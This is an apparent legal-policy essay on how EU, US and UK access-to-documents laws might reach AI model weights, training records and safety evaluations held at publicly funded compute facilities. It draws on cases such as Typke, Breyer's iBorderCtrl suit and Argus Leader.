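Some of these papers won't stay sensitive for long. In November 2025, *EU AI industrial facilities envisage treating compute access as currency* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described non-public documents on how the gigafactories would be governed, including plans to allocate computing time in proportion to investment and to guarantee some of it to open frontier models. The Council published rules on both subjects in January 2026. A refusal in November to release the plans would have been hard to defend ten weeks later.

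### Records from the public share of the time

EuroHPC JU divides the services it wants into layers. The highest layer offers finished AI services, including access to models that the operator has already installed. Half of the initial public computing time at medium-sized sites must go to this layer, and 40% at large sites. When an official uses one of these models, the official's department has the questions and answers on file, and an access law can reach them, but the weights stay with the operator.

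The highest layer also includes tools for auditing whether a system complies with the AI Act. If a ministry used one on a model it was considering adopting, it would receive a report, perhaps including test results. A public body would then hold a safety record on the model, even though the developer had never sent one to EuroHPC.

Most of the remaining public time goes to managed platforms for building models. These platforms keep a register of models and record the settings and results of each training run. A public university that trained a model this way would have unusually complete training records, and its national access law would normally cover them. Access laws are therefore most likely to yield records from the public share of a gigafactory's time, though mostly about models built by public bodies and researchers.

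### The tender's confidentiality clause

Under Section 15 of the tender specifications, a tender becomes the contracting authority's property once EuroHPC JU has opened it. The authority must treat the tender as confidential, but may disclose it in response to a request for public access after redacting passages covered by the ordinary commercial exemption.

EuroHPC requires bidders to mark the particular information they want to protect and explain why it shouldn't be released. EuroHPC then makes its own assessment. It will disregard general statements that a whole tender, or a substantial part of it, is confidential.

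Suppose a bidder attaches a letter from an AI developer that plans to rent 20,000 chips for a year. The bidder might mark the developer's name and the number of chips as confidential, explaining that rivals could use them to work out when the developer's next model is due. It would find it harder to justify marking a sentence that says the site will have guards at night. If the bidder forgot to mark the letter, EuroHPC would still have to apply the exemptions, but its officials might not realise what rivals could learn from the number of chips. The developer has the most at stake, but it depends on the bidder to mark the letter properly.

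Competitors have another way to get some of this information. After the award, a bidder that EuroHPC hasn't rejected can ask in writing for the names of the winners, the characteristics and relative advantages of their tenders, and their total prices. EuroHPC may withhold unit prices and trade secrets. The Lisbon resident, who isn't a bidder, would have to rely on the access regulation.

The clause fits the graded view rather well, because it makes companies identify their secrets before a dispute starts. Its main limitation is that it covers only tenders, not an evaluation that a customer sends EuroHPC two years later. Bidders for the medium-sized sites still have time to mark the secrets in their tenders, because EuroHPC JU extended the deadline to 4 February 2027 for those sites only.

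### Operators, hosts and tenants

The newer AI factories also have separate owners and operators. EuroHPC will own the Dutch AI factory's supercomputer, but a foundation called Stichting NLAIF will manage it, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of “AI:AT”* (2026) describes a three-way split in Austria, where EuroHPC will own the machine, the Vienna university TU Wien will house it and a company called Advanced Computing Austria will operate it. In both countries, the operator will keep most job logs and incident records.

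A requester may therefore have to use national law against the operator, and whether that law applies can depend on who owns the operator. Spain's transparency law applies to companies in which public bodies hold more than 50% of the capital. SETT, as a state body, has to answer requests in any case. If the Móra la Nova partners form a company, the law would cover it only if SETT, the Catalan government and any other public shareholders together held more than half of it. Austria's Freedom of Information Act, in force since September 2025, also applies to companies that the national audit court can examine, which generally means those with at least half their capital in public hands. Under both laws, the relevant stake is in the operating company, not in the chips.

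Other laws, such as Portugal's Law 26/2016, cover both documents that public bodies possess and documents that others hold on their behalf. If the state development bank hired a consultant to keep its file on the Sines project, the Lisbon resident could still ask the bank for the file. She couldn't use this rule to get the evaluation of a model that a tenant at Sines had trained for its own business, because the tenant would be keeping that document for itself.

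A tenant's own records are the hardest to obtain, especially if the tenant rents through a cloud company. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* calls the EU a "minority tenant" and quotes a critic who fears that co-financing reduces the Commission's ownership and influence. Losing influence seems more serious for document access than losing ownership, because a customer with a good contract could obtain evaluations without ownership.

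### The American test

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court distinguished between having a document and being able to get it. A group of private doctors and scientists had compared diabetes treatments in a long study, which the federal health department funded with grants of about $15 million. Their results suggested that a widely used drug increased the risk of death from heart disease. Other doctors doubted this and asked for the raw data. When the researchers refused, the doctors requested the data from the department under the Freedom of Information Act.

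The department could have inspected the data or taken permanent custody of it, but it had done neither. The court held that the data weren't agency records, even though the federal government had funded and supervised the researchers. The Act covers records that an agency has actually obtained, and an unused right to obtain them isn't enough. This ruling is a serious obstacle to the argument that public funding alone creates a right to a developer's evaluations.

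Nine years later, in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court set out the test that American judges still use. A publisher of tax news wanted copies of court decisions that the Justice Department had received in its cases. The department objected that the courts had written the decisions and that anyone could get them from those courts. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher. It held that a document is an agency record, whoever wrote it, if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Control means that the document came into the agency's possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties.

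When it is unclear whether an agency controls a document, the federal appeals court in Washington considers whether the author meant to give up control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes, how far its staff have read or relied on it, and whether it is part of the agency's files. An evaluation that officials read before letting a company use a government machine would probably count as under the agency's control. Nearly every factor would weigh against agency control of a company's weights if they were stored temporarily on a government disk and nobody in the agency opened them.

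Documents held by a contractor sometimes count as agency records too. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that data tapes from a smoking survey were agency records even though a contractor had them. The department had ordered the survey, relied on the results, planned to take the tapes eventually and restricted what the contractor could publish. In 2007 Congress extended the Freedom of Information Act to records that a contractor keeps for an agency for the purposes of records management. An agency therefore can't avoid the Act by having a contractor store its archive, but the amendment doesn't cover papers that a contractor keeps for its own use.

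These rules matter for the Department of Energy's partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and others, because private contractors run most of the department's laboratories. Under a department regulation, if a contract makes the contractor's records government property, the department will release them even when only the contractor has them, unless an exemption applies. However, the department releases technical data with commercial value only if it has the data itself. A requester who wanted a laboratory's incident log would therefore start with the ownership clause in the laboratory's contract. A partner company's training details would probably be out of reach, both because the company would own them and because they would have commercial value.

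In 1998, Congress partly reversed *Forsham* for research. Anyone can now request the data behind published findings from federally funded research if a federal agency used those findings in an action with the force of law, such as a regulation. The agency must then get the data from the researchers. The rule applies to grants to universities, hospitals and other non-profits, and excludes trade secrets and commercial information.

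If a university used a federal grant to test how well AI models help novices make pathogens and published the results, and an agency then relied on them in a safety regulation, a critic could use the rule to get the test data. The rule would not apply to a company that tested its own model at its own expense. It is still a useful model for legislators because it gives the public a right to seek evidence once the government relies on it, wherever that evidence is held.

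### Information held for somebody else in the UK

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers recorded information, whether or not it is in a document. Under section 3, a public authority holds information if it has it for its own purposes or another person holds it on the authority's behalf. The authority doesn't hold information that it keeps only on behalf of someone else.

The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, is a public authority under the Act, so a requester can ask it directly for usage figures and incident records. This would be impossible at a gigafactory with a purely private operator. The university also holds the evaluations its researchers carry out as part of their work. If a company stores weights on Isambard-AI and the university has no use for them, the university almost certainly keeps them on the company's behalf, so the right of access doesn't apply.

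A dispute about animal experiments shows how tribunals decide whether a public authority holds information. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection asked Newcastle University for information from licences for research on primates. The university argued that the individual researchers held the licences, but the tribunals ruled that the university held the information, a decision the Upper Tribunal confirmed in 2011. The tribunals treated "hold" as an ordinary English word that requires a suitable connection between the authority and the information. In one example from the case, an employer doesn't hold an employee's private papers just because they are in an office desk it owns.

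The example closely fits model weights stored on a rented disk. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU equivalent, has no express exclusion for documents that an institution stores for somebody else. A company whose model was on a EuroHPC machine would have to rely on the words "drawn up or received" for the same protection. It would probably succeed, but the protection is more certain under British law.

### Empire AI and CalCompute

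New York's Freedom of Information Law defines a record unusually broadly, as information kept or produced "by, with or for an agency". The law applies to state bodies and to other governmental entities that perform a governmental or proprietary function. Empire AI is a non-profit consortium with private universities among its members, so whether the law covers it is debatable.

In *Buffalo News v. Buffalo Enterprise Development Corporation* (1994), New York's highest court applied the state's public records law to a corporation that the city of Buffalo had created to promote economic development, even though it was a non-profit. Empire AI also has public money and a public purpose, but it has private members and donors, and it serves researchers rather than carrying out a city's policy. A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether the law covers it.

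A requester might avoid the problem by writing to the State University of New York, a state agency whose Buffalo campus houses the consortium's computer. In *Encore College Bookstores v. Auxiliary Service Corporation* (1995), the same court held that a list of course books was a record because a separate non-profit kept it for the university. The requester still lost because release would have harmed the company that ran the campus bookshop. Operating logs that Empire AI keeps for the university could be records on the same reasoning. Training files that a private university keeps for its own research would be much harder to bring within the law.

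California's SB 53 directs the consortium designing CalCompute to place it within the University of California if possible. The California Public Records Act applies to the university, so CalCompute's contracts, usage figures and incident records would normally be public records there unless they were exempt. If the planners choose a separate non-profit instead, CalCompute would face the same uncertainty as Empire AI.

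In the California case *Anderson-Barker v. Superior Court* (2019), a lawyer asked Los Angeles for data on impounded vehicles, which the city could view in databases belonging to private towing companies. The appeals court held that being able to view the data didn't give the city possession or control of it. A public co-owner with a live dashboard of every tenant's jobs might therefore have no duty to hand over what the dashboard shows, though this reasoning wouldn't cover any copies it saved.

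### Whether model weights are a document

A weights file easily meets the first part of the EU definition, which covers any content. In *Dufour v ECB* (2011), a case about staff databases at the European Central Bank, the General Court described a document as saved content that people can copy or consult later. People can save and copy weights, even though they can't read them like a letter.

The best-known ruling on electronic files is *Typke v Commission* (2017). Rainer Typke had taken tests to become an EU official and asked for a table of data about the questions and the candidates' answers, without their names. The EU personnel office had the data in its database but not the table, and staff would have had to program new searches to make it. The Court of Justice ruled against Typke. It held that information counts as an existing document if staff can extract it in the normal way with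 existing search tools, even if nobody has run that search before. If extraction requires a substantial investment, the result is a new document, which the institution doesn't have to create.

This ruling matters for training details. Slurm, a scheduling program that the gigafactory tender mentions, has a standard command that lists jobs by user, date and number of processors. If EuroHPC had its own copy of Slurm's job records, it couldn't refuse to run the command on the ground that nobody had generated the list before. But it could refuse to write new software that matched the jobs with power bills to estimate how efficiently each customer's code ran.

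*Typke* gives a company little basis for arguing that weights are not a document, because the weight file is already complete and copying it takes one command. The ruling does limit what a requester can do with a model. A request for EuroHPC to put 500 questions about pathogens to a model and send back the answers would be a request for a new document.

A company can point out that EuroHPC neither drew up nor received the weights. It can also argue that a document has to concern the institution's policies, activities or decisions, whereas the weights of a commercial chatbot concern the customer's business. A requester could dispute the second argument, because the gigafactory rules list the development of foundation models among the activities that EuroHPC supports. She could say that a model trained on the EU's share of the computing time is a result of EuroHPC's work. Her request would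 still fail unless the customer had delivered a copy of the weights to EuroHPC.

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a record. In *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1993), a court in Washington ruled that programs written to analyse data from a health study were records, because they fitted the data so closely that their design showed how the researchers had carried out the study. In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a federal court in California held that video-conferencing software from one of the department's contractor-run laboratories was not an agency record, because it revealed nothing about how the department was organised or made decisions. The court also held that the department didn't control the software.

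A tenant's general-purpose chatbot looks much more like the conferencing software in *Gilmore*. A model that an agency trained on its own past decisions to help make new ones looks more like the programs in *Cleary, Gottlieb*. Its weights depend on the agency's data and affect what the agency does, even though nobody can read them directly. Neither ruling binds other courts, and both were issued long before language models raised these questions.

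Under the California Public Records Act, software developed by a state or local agency isn't a public record, and the agency may sell or license it. Whether this exclusion covers model weights depends on whether they are software or data. In *Sierra Club v. Superior Court* (2013), Orange County tried to use the exclusion for a digital map of land parcels, which it wanted to license for a fee. The state's supreme court held that the exclusion covered the mapping software but not the data in the map files.

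Weights resemble the map data in that they are numbers in a file that a separate program loads. But they also determine what the system does, as a program's instructions do, and an agency could fairly argue that they are the valuable part of what it developed. A California court could rule either way on whether the exclusion covers a model trained by a state university. A private tenant couldn't use the exclusion, because no agency developed its model. It would have to argue that its weights don't relate to the conduct of the public's business, which is probably the stronger argument.

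The dispute in Galicia over a job-matching model may produce an answer sooner. After the BOSCO judgment, a Spanish authority would find it difficult to argue that software it runs isn't public information.

How a public body buys AI affects both whether access laws reach the model's weights and how exposed the weights are to theft. A ministry that takes delivery of the weights holds them, and must be ready to defend refusing a request for them. If it only rents the finished service, the weights stay with the operator, where an access law probably can't reach them, and there is one fewer copy to steal. If the rented model makes decisions about people's benefits, nobody outside can use an access law to examine it, so the ministry should at least obtain the evaluation before it signs the contract.

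## Whether commercial confidentiality covers training details and evaluations

If EuroHPC has the evaluation the Lisbon resident wants, the company will probably object that release would harm its commercial interests, because that objection can apply to far more of the document than a security concern can. Requesters in the EU have had some success disputing such harm, but have very rarely shown that the public interest outweighs it.

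The General Court of the European Union explained in *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), a judgment about an AI lie detector, that not all information about a company is commercially protected. The exemption covers sensitive information about the company's strategy, business relationships and working methods, and data that show its particular expertise. Even then, the institution normally has to explain how releasing the information would specifically and actually do harm.

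Training details fit this definition easily because they are working methods. Evaluations fit it less well because, although devising a way to get dangerous answers out of a model takes expertise, the finding that it gave them is a fact about a product.

### The iBorderCtrl documents

The lie detector was part of iBorderCtrl, a research project funded entirely by the EU. The Star's *EU’s lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021) put the cost of the trial, which ended in 2019, at EUR 4.5 million. Travellers were to answer an avatar's questions at home by webcam, and software would judge from their faces whether they were telling the truth. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, an account of his lawsuit over the project, the developers said they didn't know what the system treated as signs of lying, because it relied on machine learning. Developers of language models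 have much the same problem, so the case is a closer precedent for them than a dispute about conventional software would be.

In November 2018 Breyer asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for the papers on the project's approval and for 15 documents that the consortium of companies and universities had produced. The agency held these 15 documents because the grant agreement required the consortium to submit them. The General Court of the European Union's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), a report for the hearing, lists the documents and the agency's answers. The last column below gives the court's ruling of December 2021.

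| Documents | Agency's answer | Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report; report on profiling and stigmatisation; legal and ethical review | Refused | Release the general discussion of law and ethics; withhold the assessment of this system |
| Ethics adviser's CV and appointment | Refused | Agency gave no valid commercial reason to refuse |
| Requirements analysis | Refused | Release border procedures and the survey of existing technology; withhold the design |
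| System architecture | Refused | Release only general material repeated from other reports |
| Specifications of data-collection devices | Partly released | Also release descriptions of products on the market; withhold the consortium's recommendations |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | Also release most plans for publicity; withhold the approach to business partners |
| Yearly communication report | Already public | Not in dispute |
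| Quality plan, two progress reports, two annual reports | Refused | Agency could withhold all five |

The agency had overlooked the request for the approval papers altogether, so the court annulled that part of its decision too.

The agency argued that competitors could copy the consortium's methods and exploit its weak points when bidding for contracts. It also predicted that investors would lose interest and that disclosure could damage the members' reputations. The judges read the confidential versions, without showing them to Breyer, and tested these claims document by document.

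The court concluded that the general passages contained no know-how. They described EU border policy, summarised the relevant law and discussed the ethical questions that any automated lie detector would raise, drawing largely on public sources. The agency argued that compiling this material was intellectual work. The court accepted that a compilation can have commercial value, but only if it leads to something new, such as a scientific conclusion or an innovative strategy.

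The assessment of the actual system stayed secret. It covered how iBorderCtrl dealt with profiling, the problem of false positives and false negatives, and the safeguards the consortium had chosen. The judges reasoned that these passages referred to the consortium's technology and methods, or would let a reader identify them. They protected the progress and annual reports in full for similar reasons. An outsider could have written most of the released material from published sources.

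### What the ruling means for an evaluation

A model evaluation usually contains both general material and material specific to one company's model. The general material may include several opening pages on why biological weapons are a concern and how the law treats them, and EuroHPC would have little excuse for withholding those. A judge who followed iBorderCtrl closely could let EuroHPC withhold most of the company-specific material.

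The resident's best reply is that the court protected the assessment because it revealed know-how, which a bare result might not do. For example, the sentence "the model gave usable instructions in 12 of 200 attempts" doesn't reveal how the company built the model. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Patrick Breyer interprets the later appeal judgment as establishing that a project's results are not automatically trade secrets and that only its "tools and technologies" are protected. However, the General Court weakened this reply by letting the agency withhold the progress reports in full, although they included technical results measured against the project's own indicators. Breyer didn't challenge that finding on appeal, so the Court of Justice never had to decide whether it was right.

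The judges also rejected the agency's suggestion that the ethics reports could harm the members' commercial interests by hurting their reputations. They said anyone could see from public descriptions that such a system raised ethical concerns. This reasoning helps the resident only a little, because outsiders can guess that a powerful model poses some risk but not that it failed a particular test.

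The device specifications are the most useful comparison for training details. The court wanted the agency to release objective descriptions of products that anyone could buy, but the consortium's recommendations about which ones to use could stay secret. By the same reasoning, EuroHPC should disclose that a developer used Nvidia chips and a well-known public dataset, but it could withhold the proportions in which the developer mixed its data and the reasons for choosing them. The same applies when a public university trained the model, since the judges held that universities can have commercial interests too.

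Even full disclosure might have disappointed Breyer. He says the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted, in reply to his parliamentary questions, that the project hadn't evaluated the lie detector's error rate or whether it was higher for some groups.

### Confidentiality marks and failed redactions

The grant agreement had labelled most of the documents confidential, and the duty of secrecy ran for four years after the project's planned end. The agency said that these terms gave the documents extra protection and that researchers would stop applying for grants if it released marked documents. The Court of Justice of the European Union notes in an English summary of the ruling that the label is "not sufficient" to justify the commercial exemption. The label indicates that the content may be sensitive, but the agency still has to read it. The same applies to the confidentiality marks that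 bidders put on a gigafactory tender.

The judges did not accept that researchers would be deterred, because the access regulation already protects their legitimate interests. This reasoning may be too optimistic for AI developers, which can use private data centres instead.

Officials also botched a redaction in this case, and Breyer was able to remove the black bars from one of the communication plans. He published the full text on his website. The hidden passages included plans to approach legislators and border authorities to encourage legal reforms that would permit the technology. The General Court criticised him for not waiting for its judgment, but it also found that most of the redacted publicity plans weren't commercially sensitive.

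EuroHPC might try to rely on a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse access to a whole class of documents without examining each one. The EU courts have accepted such presumptions for several classes, including merger files and tender bids. The research agency argued in court for one covering the papers of an EU-funded research project. The judges did not decide whether it exists, because using a presumption is optional and the agency had examined each document. If EuroHPC persuaded a court to recognise a presumption for customers' files, the resident would lose much of what Breyer won.

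### Why full public funding was not enough

Breyer also argued that the public interest outweighed any commercial harm, because the EU had paid for the entire project, scientists needed to check its claims, and the technology threatened fundamental rights. He added that journalists were interested, that legislators would have to decide whether to allow the technology, and that the EU shouldn't spend money on a system it couldn't lawfully use.

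The judges agreed that people should be able to debate whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, a point EDRi welcomed in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. But they held that the debate could rely on what the consortium had to publish anyway. Under the rules of Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that funded the project, participants had to disseminate their results, subject to commercial and security limits, and supply summaries for publication. Breyer hadn't shown that this was inadequate. The court also took into account that iBorderCtrl was still research and that nobody was yet using it on ordinary travellers.

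The Court of Justice left the outcome unchanged on appeal in September 2023. According to debandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the Court accepted that EU funding for a new technology can create a genuine public interest in access. But that interest would apply to every funded project, and a requester has to show why it should outweigh the reasons for refusing the particular documents.

On appeal, the Court of Justice found two faults in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had treated the right of EU institutions and member states to see the project's results as a way of satisfying the public's interest. The Court of Justice disagreed, because those officials use the information for policy and must keep it confidential, whereas the access regulation serves everyone. The General Court had also answered the concern about fundamental rights by noting that participants were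 legally obliged to respect them. The Court of Justice said that this obligation doesn't show that participants have complied, and can't justify refusing documents that would help people check.

Neither correction helped Breyer, because the General Court had added both arguments only for completeness. The corrections could help the Lisbon resident, however. If EuroHPC told her that the AI Office had already read the full evaluation, she could answer that confidential access for a regulator is no substitute for public access. If the company pointed to its duties under the AI Act, she could say that she wanted the evaluation to see whether the company had fulfilled them. Both replies are serious objections to the view that graded disclosure removes the need for an access law.

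The argument that defeated Breyer depended on the consortium's duty to publish. A customer that buys time from a gigafactory's private partners has no such duty under the gigafactory rules. It may publish a summary under the Code of Practice or California's SB 53, and EuroHPC would then argue that the summary is enough. If the customer publishes no summary, the resident would have a stronger argument than Breyer about the lack of information, but a weaker one about public funding, since the customer paid for its own training run.

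### Drug trials and a vaccine

European judges have more experience with test data on medicines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) receives long reports on how companies tested their medicines, and it often decides to release them over the companies' objections.

PTC Therapeutics made a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. When another company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the report on a clinical trial of the drug, the agency decided to release it with some passages removed, including details of PTC's discussions with the American regulator. PTC objected that the whole report was confidential. MSD made the same argument against the release of toxicology studies on a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

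In January 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals, *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* and *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet international v EMA*. It held that the EMA didn't have to presume that such reports were confidential. A company that wanted more redactions had to tell the agency which passages would harm it if released, and how, and the companies hadn't done so specifically enough. The court departed from the advice of Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who had recommended a presumption of confidentiality for these reports.

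The result was different in case T-623/22, which concerned BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. The EMA had released much of the material, and the General Court let it withhold some numerical test results. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that most of the relevant information and conclusions were already public, and that the remaining data were limited, technical and mainly useful to competitors. The judges acknowledged that people wanted to understand how the EMA had approved vaccines in a pandemic, but said this didn't entitle them to every detailed figure. An appeal, C-38/26 P, reached the Court of Justice in 2026.

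These rulings can be reconciled because PTC and MSD tried to protect whole reports with general claims, whereas the EMA defended a small set of figures and could explain why a rival would want them. The EMA's own decision also mattered, since the judges upheld it in all three cases, whether it favoured release or secrecy. A company will need detailed arguments to stop EuroHPC from publishing an evaluation, and the resident will find it hard to get a few tables if EuroHPC prefers to withhold them and explains its reasons properly.

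AI developers have a stronger case for confidentiality than drug makers in one respect. PTC's drug had ten years of market exclusivity, so rivals who read the trial report couldn't sell a copy. AI developers have no equivalent protection, and a competitor that learned a useful training method from an evaluation could use it the same week unless a patent covered it. Breyer argued the opposite in the iBorderCtrl case, reasoning from PTC's exclusivity that the consortium had enough legal protection without secrecy. The General Court replied that information can deserve confidentiality even when intellectual property law also protects the product.

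If the company sent EuroHPC a 90-page evaluation and claimed that all of it was secret, it would probably lose, as PTC did. It would have a much better chance if it identified ten pages and explained, for example, that scores on 40 separate biology tasks would show rivals where it had concentrated its training. The rulings suggest roughly these outcomes under the commercial exemption, leaving security aside.

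| Content | Likely treatment | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| List of the risks tested and the overall conclusion | Release | PTC Therapeutics, MSD |
| Test questions and tools the company built itself | Withhold | iBorderCtrl system design |
| Detailed scores on each task | Uncertain; depends on what they reveal about training | BioNTech, against PTC Therapeutics |
| Safeguards specific to the model | Probably withhold | iBorderCtrl ethics reports |
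| Standard benchmarks and published methods | Release | iBorderCtrl survey of technology |
| Data mixture and training settings | Withhold | iBorderCtrl recommendations |

The list of risks and overall conclusion are the least certain of the entries marked for release. The General Court treated an assessment of iBorderCtrl's false positives as know-how, and a company could say the same about its conclusions. The deciding reason to release them is that leading developers already publish evaluation results when they release a model. Such a company would have to explain why disclosing a type of result it has published before would harm it now. This argument can't be used against a developer that has never published anything, so it somewhat perversely rewards secrecy.

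### Toy standards and vaccine contracts

Requesters have occasionally won on public interest grounds. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for European technical standards on toy safety, including standards for chemistry sets. Private standards bodies write these documents, own the copyright and sell copies. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2021).

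In March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed this result. FRA's *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, lists the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance among the principles at issue. The court reasoned that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects. If a manufacturer follows one, its toys are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements. The court found that people's interest in being able to read the law that protects them outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright.

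Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from a presumption of compliance. If a future standard described how to test a model for dangerous abilities, the public would have a strong claim to see it. That claim wouldn't extend to a developer's results, because a test report has no legal effects on anyone else. A resident could therefore learn what a good evaluation must contain without learning whether the developer's evaluation met that standard.

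The dispute over COVID-19 vaccine contracts is relevant to EuroHPC's documents because those contracts, like EuroHPC's off-take model, were advance commitments. In 2020 and 2021 the Commission agreed to buy vaccines in advance, initially committing about EUR 2.7 billion for over a billion doses. Members of the European Parliament and private individuals asked for the contracts and received heavily redacted versions.

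In July 2024 the General Court partly annulled the Commission's refusals in *Auken and Others v Commission* and *Courtois and Others v Commission*. The Commission hadn't shown how fuller access to the indemnity clauses, under which governments would cover certain damages the companies had to pay, would harm the companies' commercial interests. It also had to reconsider its refusal to name the officials who had declared no conflicts of interest, because without names nobody could check the declarations. The court let the Commission withhold other commercial terms, such as delivery schedules and details of production sites.

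The Commission appealed, and an advocate general gave the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion in June 2026. Unless the appeal changes the law, someone who requests a gigafactory contract has a decent chance of seeing who pays if stolen weights or a long outage cause damage. They are less likely to see the delivery timetable or the site's technical details. A requester could also ask for the evaluators' conflict-of-interest declarations, if EuroHPC holds them. The vaccine requesters won mainly because the Commission hadn't justified its redactions, and none of this involves weighing an overriding public interest against trade secrets.

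### American law after Argus Leader

A company in the United States can often keep an evaluation confidential more easily. The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. For 45 years, courts had usually asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm, and the lower courts in this case found that it wouldn't. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

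The justices left open whether the assurance is always necessary, so agencies can influence the outcome by what they promise before anyone submits a document. If the Department of Energy promised a developer that it would keep an evaluation private, the developer would easily meet the *Argus Leader* test. If the department said at the start that it would publish a summary, the developer could hardly claim later that it had expected secrecy. A promise carries more weight in the US than in the EU, where a confidentiality label only signals that officials should look carefully.

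Three justices thought the majority had gone too far and would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business. The 2016 rule that agencies must foresee harm from release has much the same effect. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a journalist wanted trial data on another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease in the PTC case. The federal appeals court in New York held that, to withhold commercial information, the agency must foresee harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted it. The court found that the agency had shown such harm was foreseeable.

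The American court, like the court in PTC, wanted an explanation of harm. Both regulators won, though the European one had chosen to publish and the American one to withhold. The journalist also couldn't ask the American judges to weigh patients' interest in the data, because the exemption doesn't allow it.

American courts limit what counts as "commercial" information. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Labor* (2025), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that reports on the race and sex of federal contractors' workers didn't qualify, even though the contractors preferred to keep them private. An evaluation probably would qualify. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the appeals court in Washington treated safety data on artificial eye lenses as commercial because manufacturers needed the data to get their products approved. But the court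 held that the data were not trade secrets, which it limited to information closely tied to making a product. Training methods fit that narrower category well, unlike most test results.

The commercial exemption covers information obtained from a person outside the government, so it doesn't easily cover the results of tests that federal scientists designed and ran themselves. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act fills this gap for joint research. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can protect results for up to five years after developing them, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. That protection can include exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.

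Suppose scientists at a Department of Energy laboratory and a developer test a model together on a jointly funded machine, under an agreement that lets the laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. Those results could stay secret until long after the model is obsolete. The law doesn't require the laboratory to use the full five years. A department that wanted graded disclosure could write a shorter period into the agreement, or promise at the outset to publish the main findings. It has the most bargaining power before the company gets access to the machine.

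### The prejudice test in the United Kingdom

British law gives requesters a better chance than American law because its commercial exemption is subject to a public interest test. The exemption covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests.

Tribunals use a test from *Hogan and Oxford City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006). The authority must identify the interest at risk and show that release could cause it real harm. An authority claiming that release "would" cause harm must show that the harm is more likely than not, while one claiming that it "would be likely to" must show a real and significant risk. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a council tried to keep its airport's deal with Ryanair secret partly to protect the airline, but it had no evidence from Ryanair about the harm.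 The tribunal refused to speculate on the airline's behalf and ordered disclosure.

The University of Bristol would face the same difficulty if it refused to release an evaluation of a model trained on Isambard-AI without first asking the developer for evidence that disclosure would cause commercial harm. If the developer supplied evidence, the university would weigh that harm against the public interest in knowing about the model's risks. It could release the overall findings and withhold the developer's test methods.

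The developer would have a stronger defence if it had given the university the evaluation in confidence. The exemption for confidential information applies only if release would let the developer sue successfully for breach of confidence. It is absolute in form, but judges allow a public interest defence to such claims, so officials still have to consider the public interest. They presume that confidences should normally be kept, whereas under the commercial exemption they presume in favour of disclosure. In *Derry*, the tribunal also held that the terms of a concluded contract weren't information the council had obtained from Ryanair. A university's hosting contract with a developer would therefore be easier for a requester to get than an evaluation the developer had sent it.

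British tribunals have dealt with AI mainly under other exemptions. In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), a tax adviser asked whether the tax authority, HMRC, used AI to handle claims for research tax credits. HMRC refused to confirm or deny that it had the information, saying that an answer could help fraudsters. The First-tier Tribunal ordered it to answer, giving weight to the public's interest in knowing whether officials used AI on taxpayers' claims. The ruling offers little guidance on trade secrets, but if a university used a commercial model to make decisions about students, a tribunal would probably give similar weight to the public's interest in knowing how the university had tested the model.

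## Whether security exemptions cover evaluations and incident records

The tribunal that ordered HMRC to say whether it used AI could weigh the public's interest in an answer against the risk of fraud. EuroHPC can't weigh the public's interest once public security is at stake, because that exemption is absolute. The Lisbon resident can still dispute how real the danger is, and the outcome then depends on how closely a court will review the claimed danger.

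Suppose she asks this time for both the evaluation of the company's model and a report on an intrusion at the supercomputer's site, in which someone logged in with an administrator's stolen password. The evaluation describes how the model behaves, while the intrusion report describes the facility's defences and may reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. A sensible security exemption would treat them differently, but legislators mostly had police work and military secrets in mind when they wrote these exemptions.

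### Wide discretion and light review

The leading case is *Sison v Council*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2007). In October 2002 the Council put Jose Maria Sison on a list of terrorism suspects whose assets were to be frozen. He asked for the documents behind the decision and the names of the states that had supplied them. The Council refused to release any part of the documents, and Sison lost in both EU courts.

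The Court of Justice held that an institution has wide discretion to decide whether releasing a document would undermine public security. Judges check only whether the institution followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right, and avoided manifest error and misuse of its powers. The court noted that legislators had considered limiting the exemption to releases that would "significantly undermine" security but had not adopted that limit.

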